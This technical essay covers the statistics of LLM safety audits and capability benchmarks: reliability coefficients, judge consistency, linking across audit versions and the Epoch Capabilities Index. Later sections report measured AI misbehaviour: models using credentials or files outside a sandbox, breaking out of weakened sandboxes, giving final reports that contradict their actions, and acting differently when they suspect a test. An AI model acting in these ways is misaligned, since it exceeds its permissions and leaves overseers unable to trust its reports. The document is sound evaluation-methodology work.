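| 10 samples in 1 wording, counting wording | 2.2 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 2 samples in each of 5 wordings | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The standard error in each row is the same for both sets of models. Only the differences between the models have changed.

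Repeating the audit with the same wording will not reveal the problem, because each model's wording effect is the same in both runs and so looks like a real difference between models. With ten samples per scenario, the correlation between the two runs is $20/20.66$, or 0.97, although the reliability is 0.77. For the models that differ by 1 point, the correlation is $5/5.66$, or 0.88, although the reliability is 0.18.

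The *Spearman–Brown formula*, which predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes $k$ times as long, fails here for the same reason. From a reliability $\rho$, it predicts

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Stanford AIMS Lab uses the Spearman-Brown formula to explain why long benchmarks can rank models well even though a single answer in its example has a reliability of only about 0.09. A hundred such answers reach 0.91. The formula assumes that each added answer has independent errors. Ten samples meet that assumption when sampling is the only source of error, and the formula correctly predicts that reliability rises from 0.71 with one sample to 0.96 with ten. When prompt wording also counts as a source of error, reliability with one sample is 0.60, and the formula predicts 0.94 for ten. The actual reliability is 0.77 because all ten samples share one wording.

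### Perfect retests

At temperature zero, each model may give the same answers in both runs. The retest correlation is then exactly 1, provided the models' scores are not all equal, even if the test measures something irrelevant, such as the number of letters in each model's name. In the example above, removing the sampling noise and changing nothing else would still leave a reliability of 0.80 for the models that differ by 4 points and 0.20 for those that differ by 1. Lin adds that retests at temperature zero do not test for the effects of wording or model updates.

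*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a small pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave each the same score both times. The retest coefficient was 1.000, and Zhu points out that it would have been 1.000 however good or bad the judge was.

Stored replies can also make retests look perfect. In the study of 42 systems, 99.8% of the repeated judgements were initially copies saved by a gateway, and the fault was found only through an identifier logged with every response.

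To learn something from a judge that gives identical scores on every run, Zhu proposes scoring the same responses under several wordings of the instructions. In simulations of a judge that was perfectly consistent within each wording but not between them, the coefficient for a single wording averaged 0.87. Estimates from three wordings were imprecise, with nine in ten simulated studies giving values between 0.67 and 0.99.

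### A coefficient that an error-free judge would share

Zhu's main experiment shows how easily a reader can attribute a reliability coefficient to the wrong source. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 210 short answers to science questions against checklists of ten points each. Zhu built the answers from known points, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

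A judge that never erred would have scored almost the same KR-20, so the value of 0.52 doesn't show that this judge's reliability was mediocre. The value depends largely on the answers and checklists. The two coefficients are so close partly by coincidence. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors tended to fall on the same answers, which made the checklist points look more closely related and raised the coefficient again. The 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −0.07 to +0.07, so the errors may still have had a modest effect.

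Zhu then simulated banks of answers that differed more or less in quality, with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%. KR-20 went from 0.01, when all answers were equally good on average, to 0.68, when they ranged from very poor to very good. A short calculation gives nearly the same figures. If the share of points that an answer contains averages one half and has variance $v$ across answers, then for $K$ points

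$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{Kv}{Kv + \tfrac14 - v}.$$

A judge that flips a share $e$ of its verdicts at random multiplies $v$ by $(1-2e)^2$, which is 0.82 at this error rate. In Zhu's most varied bank, the errors reduce $v$ from 0.053 to 0.044, and the formula gives 0.68. Where all answers are equally good, $v$ and KR-20 are both zero. In the simulations, a judge with 20% errors on the most varied bank scored slightly higher (0.457) than one with 10% errors on a narrower bank (0.451).

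Psychometricians call this *range restriction*. The less the test takers differ, the lower the coefficient, even if the instrument is equally accurate. This makes fixed thresholds risky. Choi and colleagues tested judges with edited prompts and took a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu objects to this interpretation, since the coefficient also depends on how much the judged samples vary in quality.

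In an extreme case from *The Dice Roll Method*, five repeats per question gave a reliability coefficient of 0.96 across 250 different questions about brands, but 0.27 (95% interval 0 to 0.52) across five versions of one question about gifts. The second coefficient is low because the paper treats differences between questions as signal, and the five versions hardly differ. An auditor who regards wording as error would welcome the low figure, since it suggests that the wording mattered little compared with sampling. Under the paper's rule, the number of runs needed to reach 0.80 is four times the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. This is about one run for the 250 questions and 54 for the five versions, or 18 at the upper end of the interval. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but these came from synthetic data, and the author withdrew them.

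AI models' scores differ less as the comparison becomes more relevant. *Ask Which, Not How Good* also used a set of questions chosen because systems scored differently on them, and there differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores. Among ten current frontier models, the figure was 1.9%. A single judge would have a 45 to 49% chance of putting two neighbours in the top ten in the wrong order.

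Safety audits face an additional problem when the best models seldom fail. Stanford AIMS Lab defines a *conditional reliability*, which applies to test takers at one level of performance:

$$\rho(\theta) = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2\sum_j P_j(1-P_j)}.$$

Here $P_j$ is the failure probability on scenario $j$ at that level, and $\sigma_p$ is the spread of the models on the log-odds scale. With $\sigma_p = 1$ and 100 scenarios, the conditional reliability is 0.91 for models that fail each scenario 12% of the time, but about zero for models that fail each scenario 1% of the time. An average over the whole group would hide this difference, and the safest models are often the ones a developer most needs to compare.

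### Which models make up the population

A reliability coefficient describes a population of test takers, and auditors rarely have a convincing population. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a generalizability coefficient for safety scores from five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 59% of the random variance, so a model's standing depended heavily on the benchmark. Three checks with slightly different data gave coefficients of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00. All three intervals started at zero, and the highest upper bound was 0.89.

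Intervals that wide are to be expected with five models. If an auditor calculates a reliability of 0.77 and knows the error variance exactly, the 95% interval still runs from 0.37 to 0.97 with five models and from 0.67 to 0.86 with 42. More samples per model would not narrow either interval much, because the uncertainty comes from the number of models.

Even these calculations assume that the models are independent draws from some population. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that language models are not independent, and *Knowledge without Wisdom*, a study of how models judge teaching, offers evidence for this. In that study, 16 models rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, and their ratings agreed more with one another than with those of human experts. Sixteen models this similar provide less information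 about models in general than sixteen independent models would.

Grouping models by developer only partly solves the problem. In the questionnaire study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical profiles, so counting them as two test takers adds little information. Gemini 2.5 Flash and its smaller Lite version also share a developer, but their profiles differed clearly.

A reliability coefficient can still describe the models tested. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) averaged each model's answers over many runs before calculating alpha, so the sample was 25 models rather than hundreds of runs. Alpha was between 0.93 and 0.97, and scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or more. The paper presents these correlations as evidence of stability within the 25 models and does not extend them to new ones.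 It also claims reliability only for the models' self-reports, which can differ from their behavior.

### What to report

For one model, an auditor should give the failure rate with a standard error and leave out the reliability coefficient. The report should state whether the standard error covers only the tested scenarios or also similar ones, and how many scenarios, wordings and samples it is based on. If repeats are available, the variance components are also worth publishing, because other auditors can use them to plan their own tests. Lin suggests running the model until the estimate is precise enough, for example until the 95% interval for an average on a five-point scale is within 0.2 points either way.

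For a ranking, the most useful figure is the smallest difference between two models that the audit can distinguish from noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* calculates it as $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$, where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the error variance of one model's score relative to the others. In the example with ten samples and one wording, it is 6.0 points, and spreading the samples over five wordings reduces it to 3.3. These figures hold whether the models differ by 4 points or by 1. They are also easier to estimate than a coefficient, which depends on the variance between systems. In the 42-system study, the interval for the smallest detectable difference was about 7% either way, while the interval for the variance between systems exceeded 100%. An auditor who publishes a coefficient should also report the number of models, the spread of their scores and the sources of variation that count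 as error.

A detectable difference between models is also a better guide to their ranking than each model's consistency. In the programming study, the median correlation between a model's attempts at the same problem was 0.74, but 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

A pass mark requires a different calculation, because an error that shifts all models equally no longer cancels out. The psychometric coefficients for pass marks are easy to misread. When Zhu set the pass mark at five of the ten checklist points, the judge made the correct pass-or-fail decision for 92.8% of answers. The *dependability index*, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for the error-free verdicts. Another standard method, Livingston–Lewis, estimates how often a decision matches the one that a much longer checklist would give. Its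 accuracy estimates were 81% for the judge and 78% for the error-free verdicts. To measure how often its judge decides wrongly, a team has to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with correct ones, and report false passes and false failures separately.

For the target model, the auditor can calculate the chance of a wrong decision from the standard error. Suppose a developer will hold back any model that fails more than 15% of these 100 scenarios, averaged over sensible wordings, and that shared and model-specific wording effects together shift a model's rate by 3 points. With ten samples per scenario in one wording, the standard error is 3.1 points. A model with a true failure rate of 12% then has a 17% chance of being held back, and one with a true rate of 18% has about the same chance of being released. With two samples per scenario in each of five wordings, the standard error is 1.6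 points and both chances fall to about 3%.

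## How the error carries into comparisons between model generations

Audits often change between model generations, which makes it harder to tell whether a new model behaves better than the one it replaces. Anthropic's in-house audit once used about 1,150 scenarios, according to hugobowne, and by September 2026 it used about 2,100. If a model fails 10% of the scenarios in the old audit and its successor fails 11% of those in the new one, the successor may be worse, or the new scenarios may be harder. To compare the two scores, an auditor has to convert them to a common scale, which adds error to that from sampling and wording.

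### Shared models and shared scenarios

Programmes that test people face the same problem every time they replace a set of questions. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists the designs they use. In a single-group design, the same people take both versions. In an anchor-test design, different groups take the old and new versions, but both groups also answer a common set of questions. An auditor can likewise run the same models on both versions, or keep some scenarios in both. These shared models or scenarios are the *anchors*.

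When people take two versions of a test, practice and fatigue from the first affect their scores on the second, so a counterbalanced design has half of them take the new version first. Models don't need counterbalancing as long as each conversation starts without context from earlier ones.

Models can be hard to keep available as anchors because a developer may retire a model or change it without notice. To check for a change, the auditor can rerun the old version and compare the new result with the stored one. For the earlier 100-scenario audit with ten samples per scenario, the difference should have a standard error of only 1.1 points if nothing has changed. Open-weight models are the safest anchors because anyone can keep a copy of the files, but they may behave quite differently from the commercial models whose scores need converting.

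If the old version of the audit still works, the auditor can avoid linking by running the new model on it and comparing the result with the old model's stored score. But an audit like Petri's depends on an auditor model and a judge, and developers retire those too. Losing the judge is the smaller problem, because a new judge can mark the saved transcripts of both generations, whereas a retired auditor model can't hold new conversations.

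### Mean linking and its standard error

The simplest way to link two versions is *mean linking*, which assumes that the new version shifts every model's score by the same amount, apart from random deviations. If anchor model $a$ scores $X_a$ on the old version and $Y_a$ on the new one, and there are $A$ anchor models, the estimated shift is

$$\hat B = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}(Y_a - X_a).$$

The auditor adds $\hat B$ to any old score to put it on the new scale. Here is an invented example with four anchor models:

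| Failure rate | Old version | New version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8% | 16% | 8 |
| Model 2 | 12% | 13% | 1 |
| Model 3 | 15% | 20% | 5 |
| Model 4 | 21% | 23% | 2 |
| Average | 14% | 18% | 4 |

A retired model's 10% failure rate on the old version converts to 14% on the new one. If its successor fails 11% of the new version, the successor looks slightly worse on raw scores but three points better on linked scores.

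The differences in the last column vary for two reasons. Each score contains sampling noise, with a variance of $V_{\text{pred}}/(NK)$ for $N$ scenarios and $K$ samples of each. The new version may also be harder for some models than for others, however many samples the auditor takes. If this *model-by-version effect* has a standard deviation of $\sigma_{mv}$ across models, the variance of one difference is $\sigma_{mv}^2 + 2V_{\text{pred}}/(NK)$, and the *standard error of linking* is

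$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat B) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{mv}^2 + 2V_{\text{pred}}/(NK)}{A}}.$$

Take four anchor models, 100 scenarios per version, the usual prediction variance of 0.066 and a model-by-version effect of 3 points. With one sample per scenario,

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat B) = \sqrt{\frac{0.03^2 + 2(0.066)/100}{4}} = 0.024,$$

or 2.4 points. Ten samples per scenario reduce it to 1.6 points. No number of samples can bring it below 1.5, because the model-by-version effect remains.

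An auditor can estimate the standard error without knowing its components by dividing the standard deviation of the observed differences by $\sqrt{A}$. In the table, the standard deviation is 3.2 points and the standard error is 1.6. But a standard deviation estimated from four differences is very uncertain, so the 95% interval for the shift is wider than usual, at about 5 points either way. The auditor therefore can't even conclude from these four models that the new version is harder.

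More anchor models help more than more samples. Each of these designs takes 8,000 conversations:

| Anchor models | Samples per scenario | Standard error of linking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.7 |

A constant shift is also implausible for models that rarely fail. Mean linking that adds four percentage points converts a failure rate of 14% to 18% and one of 1% to 5%. If the new version instead shifts every model equally on the log-odds scale, a shift that takes 14% to 18% takes 1% only to 1.3%. A successor to the 1% model with a 3% failure rate on the new version would therefore look better under mean linking but worse under the log-odds shift. The auditor needs anchor models that fail about as rarely as the models being compared.

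### The retired model's own shift

The standard error of linking describes the average shift, but the retired model has its own model-by-version effect, which the anchors can't reveal. The comparison subtracts the converted old score from the successor's new score, so its variance is

$$\frac{2V_{\text{pred}}}{NK} + \sigma_{mv}^2 + \mathrm{SE}(\hat B)^2.$$

With ten samples per scenario and four anchors, this gives a standard error of 3.6 points, more than the three-point improvement in the example. Unlimited anchor models would reduce it only to 3.2. If the retired model could still be run on the new version, the standard error on those scenarios would be 1.1 points.

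Choosing the right anchors can recover some of this. Suppose half of the variance in the model-by-version effect is common to all models from one developer, perhaps because their training was similar. If the anchors and the retired model share a developer, the link removes the common part and the standard error falls from 3.6 to 2.7 points. If the retired model comes from a different developer, the common part raises the standard error to 4.0 points. Four Claude models would thus be better anchors for converting a fifth Claude model's score than for converting GPT-5's.

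### Chains of links

A developer that revises its audit with every release needs several links to compare distant generations. The variances of independent errors add, so four links, each with a standard error of 1.6 points, have a combined standard error of $\sqrt{4} \times 1.6$, or 3.2 points. A total improvement of five points would be within the uncertainty of the links alone.

Running the same four anchor models on every version avoids this growth. The chain adds the shift from version 1 to version 2, the shift from 2 to 3, and so on. Each anchor's score on version 2 is added in the first shift and subtracted in the second, so it cancels. Only the scores on the first and last versions remain, and the standard error stays at 1.6 points as long as the shift between those two versions varies no more from model to model than the shift between neighbouring versions.

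Errors can also accumulate faster than in the independent case, for example when a team writes each new version around its current model's known failures and then uses that model as the anchor. Each new version is then harder for that model than for others, so the link overestimates the shift. Older models' converted scores come out too high, and progress looks faster than it was. If four links each err by 1.6 points in the same direction, the total error is 6.4 points.

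### New wording in the new version

Even if the scenarios stay the same, new instructions can affect some models more than others, which is called a model-by-version effect. If a team rewrites its instructions and the failure rate rises from 12% to 16% between model generations, the team can't tell from those figures whether the model or the wording caused the increase. Anchor models solve part of the problem, because linking the versions through them removes any shift that the new wording causes equally in all models.

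The link does not correct for shifts specific to one model. In the reliability calculations, each wording shifted each model's score by its own amount, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between a model's scores on two versions includes a shift from each wording, and together these give it a standard deviation of 2.8 points. New instructions alone could therefore account for nearly all of the 3-point effect assumed above.

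How much an auditor gains by rerunning the old model then depends on the definition of the true score. On the fixed-instrument view, both models' scores under the new instructions are what the auditor wants, and the comparison has a standard error of 1.1 points. An auditor who wants each model's average over all sensible wordings gets these standard errors, with ten samples per scenario in total:

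| Comparison of an old and a new model | One wording per version | Five wordings per version |
|---|---|---|
| Old score converted with four anchor models | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Old model rerun on the new version | 3.1 | 1.7 |

For this second auditor, rerunning the old model reduces the error by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, while using five wordings reduces it by about 1.5. A rerun removes the difference between the two versions but leaves any advantage the new wording gives either model. With five wordings, the auditor could also estimate this model-specific effect, after correcting for sampling noise.

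### The choice of anchor scenarios

When scenarios are the anchors, the auditor compares the old and new models on the scenarios they share. Psychometricians usually make this kind of comparison on the log-odds scale. In their simplest model, a test taker's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. They estimate each question's difficulty separately in two groups. If the second group is more able, every anchor question should look easier in that group by the same amount, which is the difference in ability between the groups.

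In practice, the anchors disagree. A question may be unusually hard for one group even among people of equal ability, which psychometricians call *differential item functioning*. Robitzsch (2023), in *Linking Error in the 2PL Model*, calls the resulting uncertainty the *linking error*. If the differences in difficulty have a standard deviation of $\tau$ across questions and there are $I$ anchors, the linking error in the simplest case is

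$$\mathrm{LE} = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt I}.$$

This error comes from the choice of questions, so it remains even if infinitely many people take the test, whereas the ordinary standard error comes from the choice of people and shrinks as more of them take it. When an auditor compares two particular models, repeated samples correspond to the test-takers, so taking more samples reduces the sampling error but not the error from the choice of anchor scenarios.

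Suppose an audit keeps 25 scenarios from its old version, and the change in failure probability from the old model to the new one has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across scenarios like these, because training fixed some failures but not others. The linking error is $20/\sqrt{25}$, or 4 points. With ten samples of each scenario from each model, the sampling error is 2.3 points, and the total error is $\sqrt{4^2 + 2.3^2}$, or 4.6 points. Unlimited sampling of the same 25 scenarios would reduce the total only to 4 points.

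An auditor can easily count the sampling error twice in such a calculation. The observed changes on the 25 scenarios contain sampling noise as well as real differences, so an auditor who estimates the linking error from their spread will get 4.6 points on average instead of 4. Adding the sampling error again gives 5.2. Robitzsch (2024), in *Linking Error Estimation in Stocking–Lord Linking*, subtracts the sampling part first. In simulations of a more complex linking method, confidence intervals with this correction performed better than intervals without it and intervals that ignored the linking error.

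Similar anchors provide less information than the same number of dissimilar ones. Robitzsch's earlier paper points out that exam questions about the same text tend to shift together, and that ignoring this makes the linking error look too small.

All of these calculations assume that the anchors are typical scenarios. Surviving scenarios often aren't, because developers have had the most time to fix failures on them. Anthropic's September system card gives an example from training, where a classifier flagged episodes in which a model used or searched for credentials it should not have had. In a fixed set of training environments that dated back to the earliest models compared, every model's rate was below 0.01%, and the classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1. Over Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer environments, the rate was 0.43%, counting attempts that the model abandoned.

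Comparing the models only in the shared environments would suggest that the problem had disappeared. The full rate shows that it had not, but it can't show whether Mythos 5.1 is worse than its predecessors, because they never trained in some of the newer environments. Anthropic would have to run the older models in those environments to find out.

### One scale for dozens of benchmarks

Tests of capability need even more linking than audits, since they stop distinguishing between models once most models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. The work came from the research organisation Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

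$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The data covered 179 models but contained only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The links to the newest benchmarks are weakest because few models have done well on them. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks.

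The method has no separate term for run-to-run noise. It takes each score as a single number and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared prediction errors. It weights every score equally, although a score of 50% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions, and 7.9 points on a benchmark with 40 questions.

The published error bars do not measure this noise either. Ho and colleagues set them by changing one model's capability until the total squared error rose by 5%. By the usual rules of regression, and with all other estimates held fixed, a 5% rise corresponds to about seven standard errors, given 1,324 scores and 253 fitted parameters. So the bars are wide, but they have no stated probability of containing the true value. They also depend on the size of the dataset. Doubling the data with scores from unrelated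 models would double the total error and make an unchanged model's bars about 40% wider.

When a model had scores from several evaluation settings, the researchers kept the highest, according to a footnote in the paper. This favours models that people have tested in more ways. If four settings are equally good and each score has a sampling error of 2 points, the best of the four will be 2.1 points too high on average. Near a score of 50%, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, that equals 0.08 capability units, or nearly two months of progress at the frontier. A model with only one score per benchmark doesn't have this upward bias. The effect on a model's final capability estimate is smaller if only some of its scores are the best of several.

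Real differences between settings raise the maximum further, which may be intended in a capability test. But the maximum is not a true score under any definition that averages over samples or wordings. A fair comparison between generations would need to try the same number of settings for each model, then rerun each model's best setting.

Ho and colleagues examined the choice of benchmarks. Changing the benchmark that fixes the zero and unit of the scale made little difference, but this is a weak test because the choice affects little in their equation besides the scale's labels. They also dropped benchmarks at random, which is a more informative test. Over 100 random selections, the estimated rate of progress had a median of 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. This variation is analogous to Robitzsch's linking error, with benchmarks in place of questions.

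They also found model-by-benchmark effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-Bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. If coding benchmarks replaced image benchmarks from one year to the next, that change alone would make Claude models seem to improve faster than their rivals.

### The current Epoch index

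Epoch AI now publishes the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer statistical fit that estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model a 90% interval. Uncertainty about a benchmark's difficulty therefore carries over into the capability estimates for models tested on it, which the older error bars did not allow for.

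The new version has a noise term for each benchmark, which combines run-to-run variation, differences in settings and the particular strengths of individual models. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and 8 times on the hardest problems in MATH, and shows one standard error either side of the score. It therefore treats sampling noise as error to average away. The index loses some of the information from these repeated runs because its noise term is the same size for every model on a benchmark, however many runs are behind each score.

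The same error in a score matters more on benchmarks with a lower slope. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, an error of 5 percentage points near the middle of the range corresponds to about 1 index point. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it corresponds to about 2.5. When the index began, 5 index points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, measured by how long the task takes people.

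Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two values therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift when new results for other models arrive, because the fit uses all the data at once. Comparisons between generations should therefore use values from the same edition of the index.

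Even within one edition, comparing two models' intervals can mislead. Models tested on the same benchmarks share the errors in those benchmarks' estimated difficulties, and these errors largely cancel in the difference between the models. This may explain why the commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, observes that the error bars on Anthropic's own version of the index are wide in theory but that, in his experience, the measurements mostly contain much less error.

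The index is a latent variable model that treats benchmarks as imperfect indicators of one underlying capability. When a model's score on one benchmark differs from its expected score, the index counts the difference as error. This resembles the view that wordings are a sample, whereas on the fixed-instrument view the difference would be a result rather than error.

### Successive Claude models on one audit

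Anthropic's comparisons mostly avoid the need for linking. For the September system card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions per model, roughly two for each scenario. Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards acted as auditors, and Mythos 5 was also the judge. The description implies that Anthropic also ran this audit on older models such as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 instead of reusing their earlier scores. For a separate test of how often models mention a grader, the card states that Anthropic drew fresh samples from Opus 5 on the same tasks and used the same judge.

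This practice fits the fixed-instrument view. According to the card, the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios. A reader who wants to compare Mythos 5.1 with a model that appears only in an older card has no audit that covers both. Subtracting one published score from the other would assume that the change in audit version had no effect on the scores.

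With so many sessions, sampling noise is a minor problem. If the behaviour varied as much as in the 100-scenario audit, the difference between two models on these scenarios would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. An error bar based on the spread between sessions can cover sampling noise and the choice of scenarios, but not the effects that the auditor models and the judge have on particular target models, because every session shares them. Mythos 5 judged both its own transcripts and its successor's, so any leniency towards itself would make the successor's improvement look too small.

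Some scenarios also favour one generation over another. Anthropic begins some sessions with real transcripts from its staff's use of Claude, including some in which a model had behaved badly. It does this sparingly because, as it acknowledges in the card, transcripts written by one model are unnatural for a newer one. The designers therefore know about this model-by-version effect in advance.

The card's figures on dishonesty during training show why models should be compared on the same tests. A classifier flagged episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. In environments that all the models shared, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, but Opus 4.6's rate over its full training mix was about 0.45%. Comparing that overall rate with Mythos 5.1's rate in the shared environments would understate the improvement by about a third.

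Auditors cannot always rerun an old model, and sometimes the test changes between models. In one outside evaluation, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. The evaluators searched their records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. They had tested Opus 5 only after repairing the flaw, so its clean record provides no evidence about what it would have done with the flaw present.

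A more recent comparison shows how much can be learned when several generations face the same test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out of a deliberately weakened sandbox. This table adds the standard error for one sample per scenario:

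| Model | Used files or credentials outside the sandbox | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 1.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 1.1 |

The order of the first two models could easily be due to chance. The drop from 21% to 3.1% is far too large to be sampling noise, and it is larger than the effect careful paraphrases usually have on average rates.

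The test may still not measure the same thing in each generation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Suppose two models both fail 20% of the time when they take a situation to be real and 2% when they suspect a test. If the older one is suspicious in 20% of scenarios and the newer one in 60%, the audit will show failure rates of 16.4% and 9.2%, although the two would behave identically in real use. Running both models on the same scenarios, taking more samples, or adding wordings that look just as artificial won't correct this. An auditor can report failure rates separately for transcripts with and without expressed suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Records of how each model behaves in actual use provide a better check.
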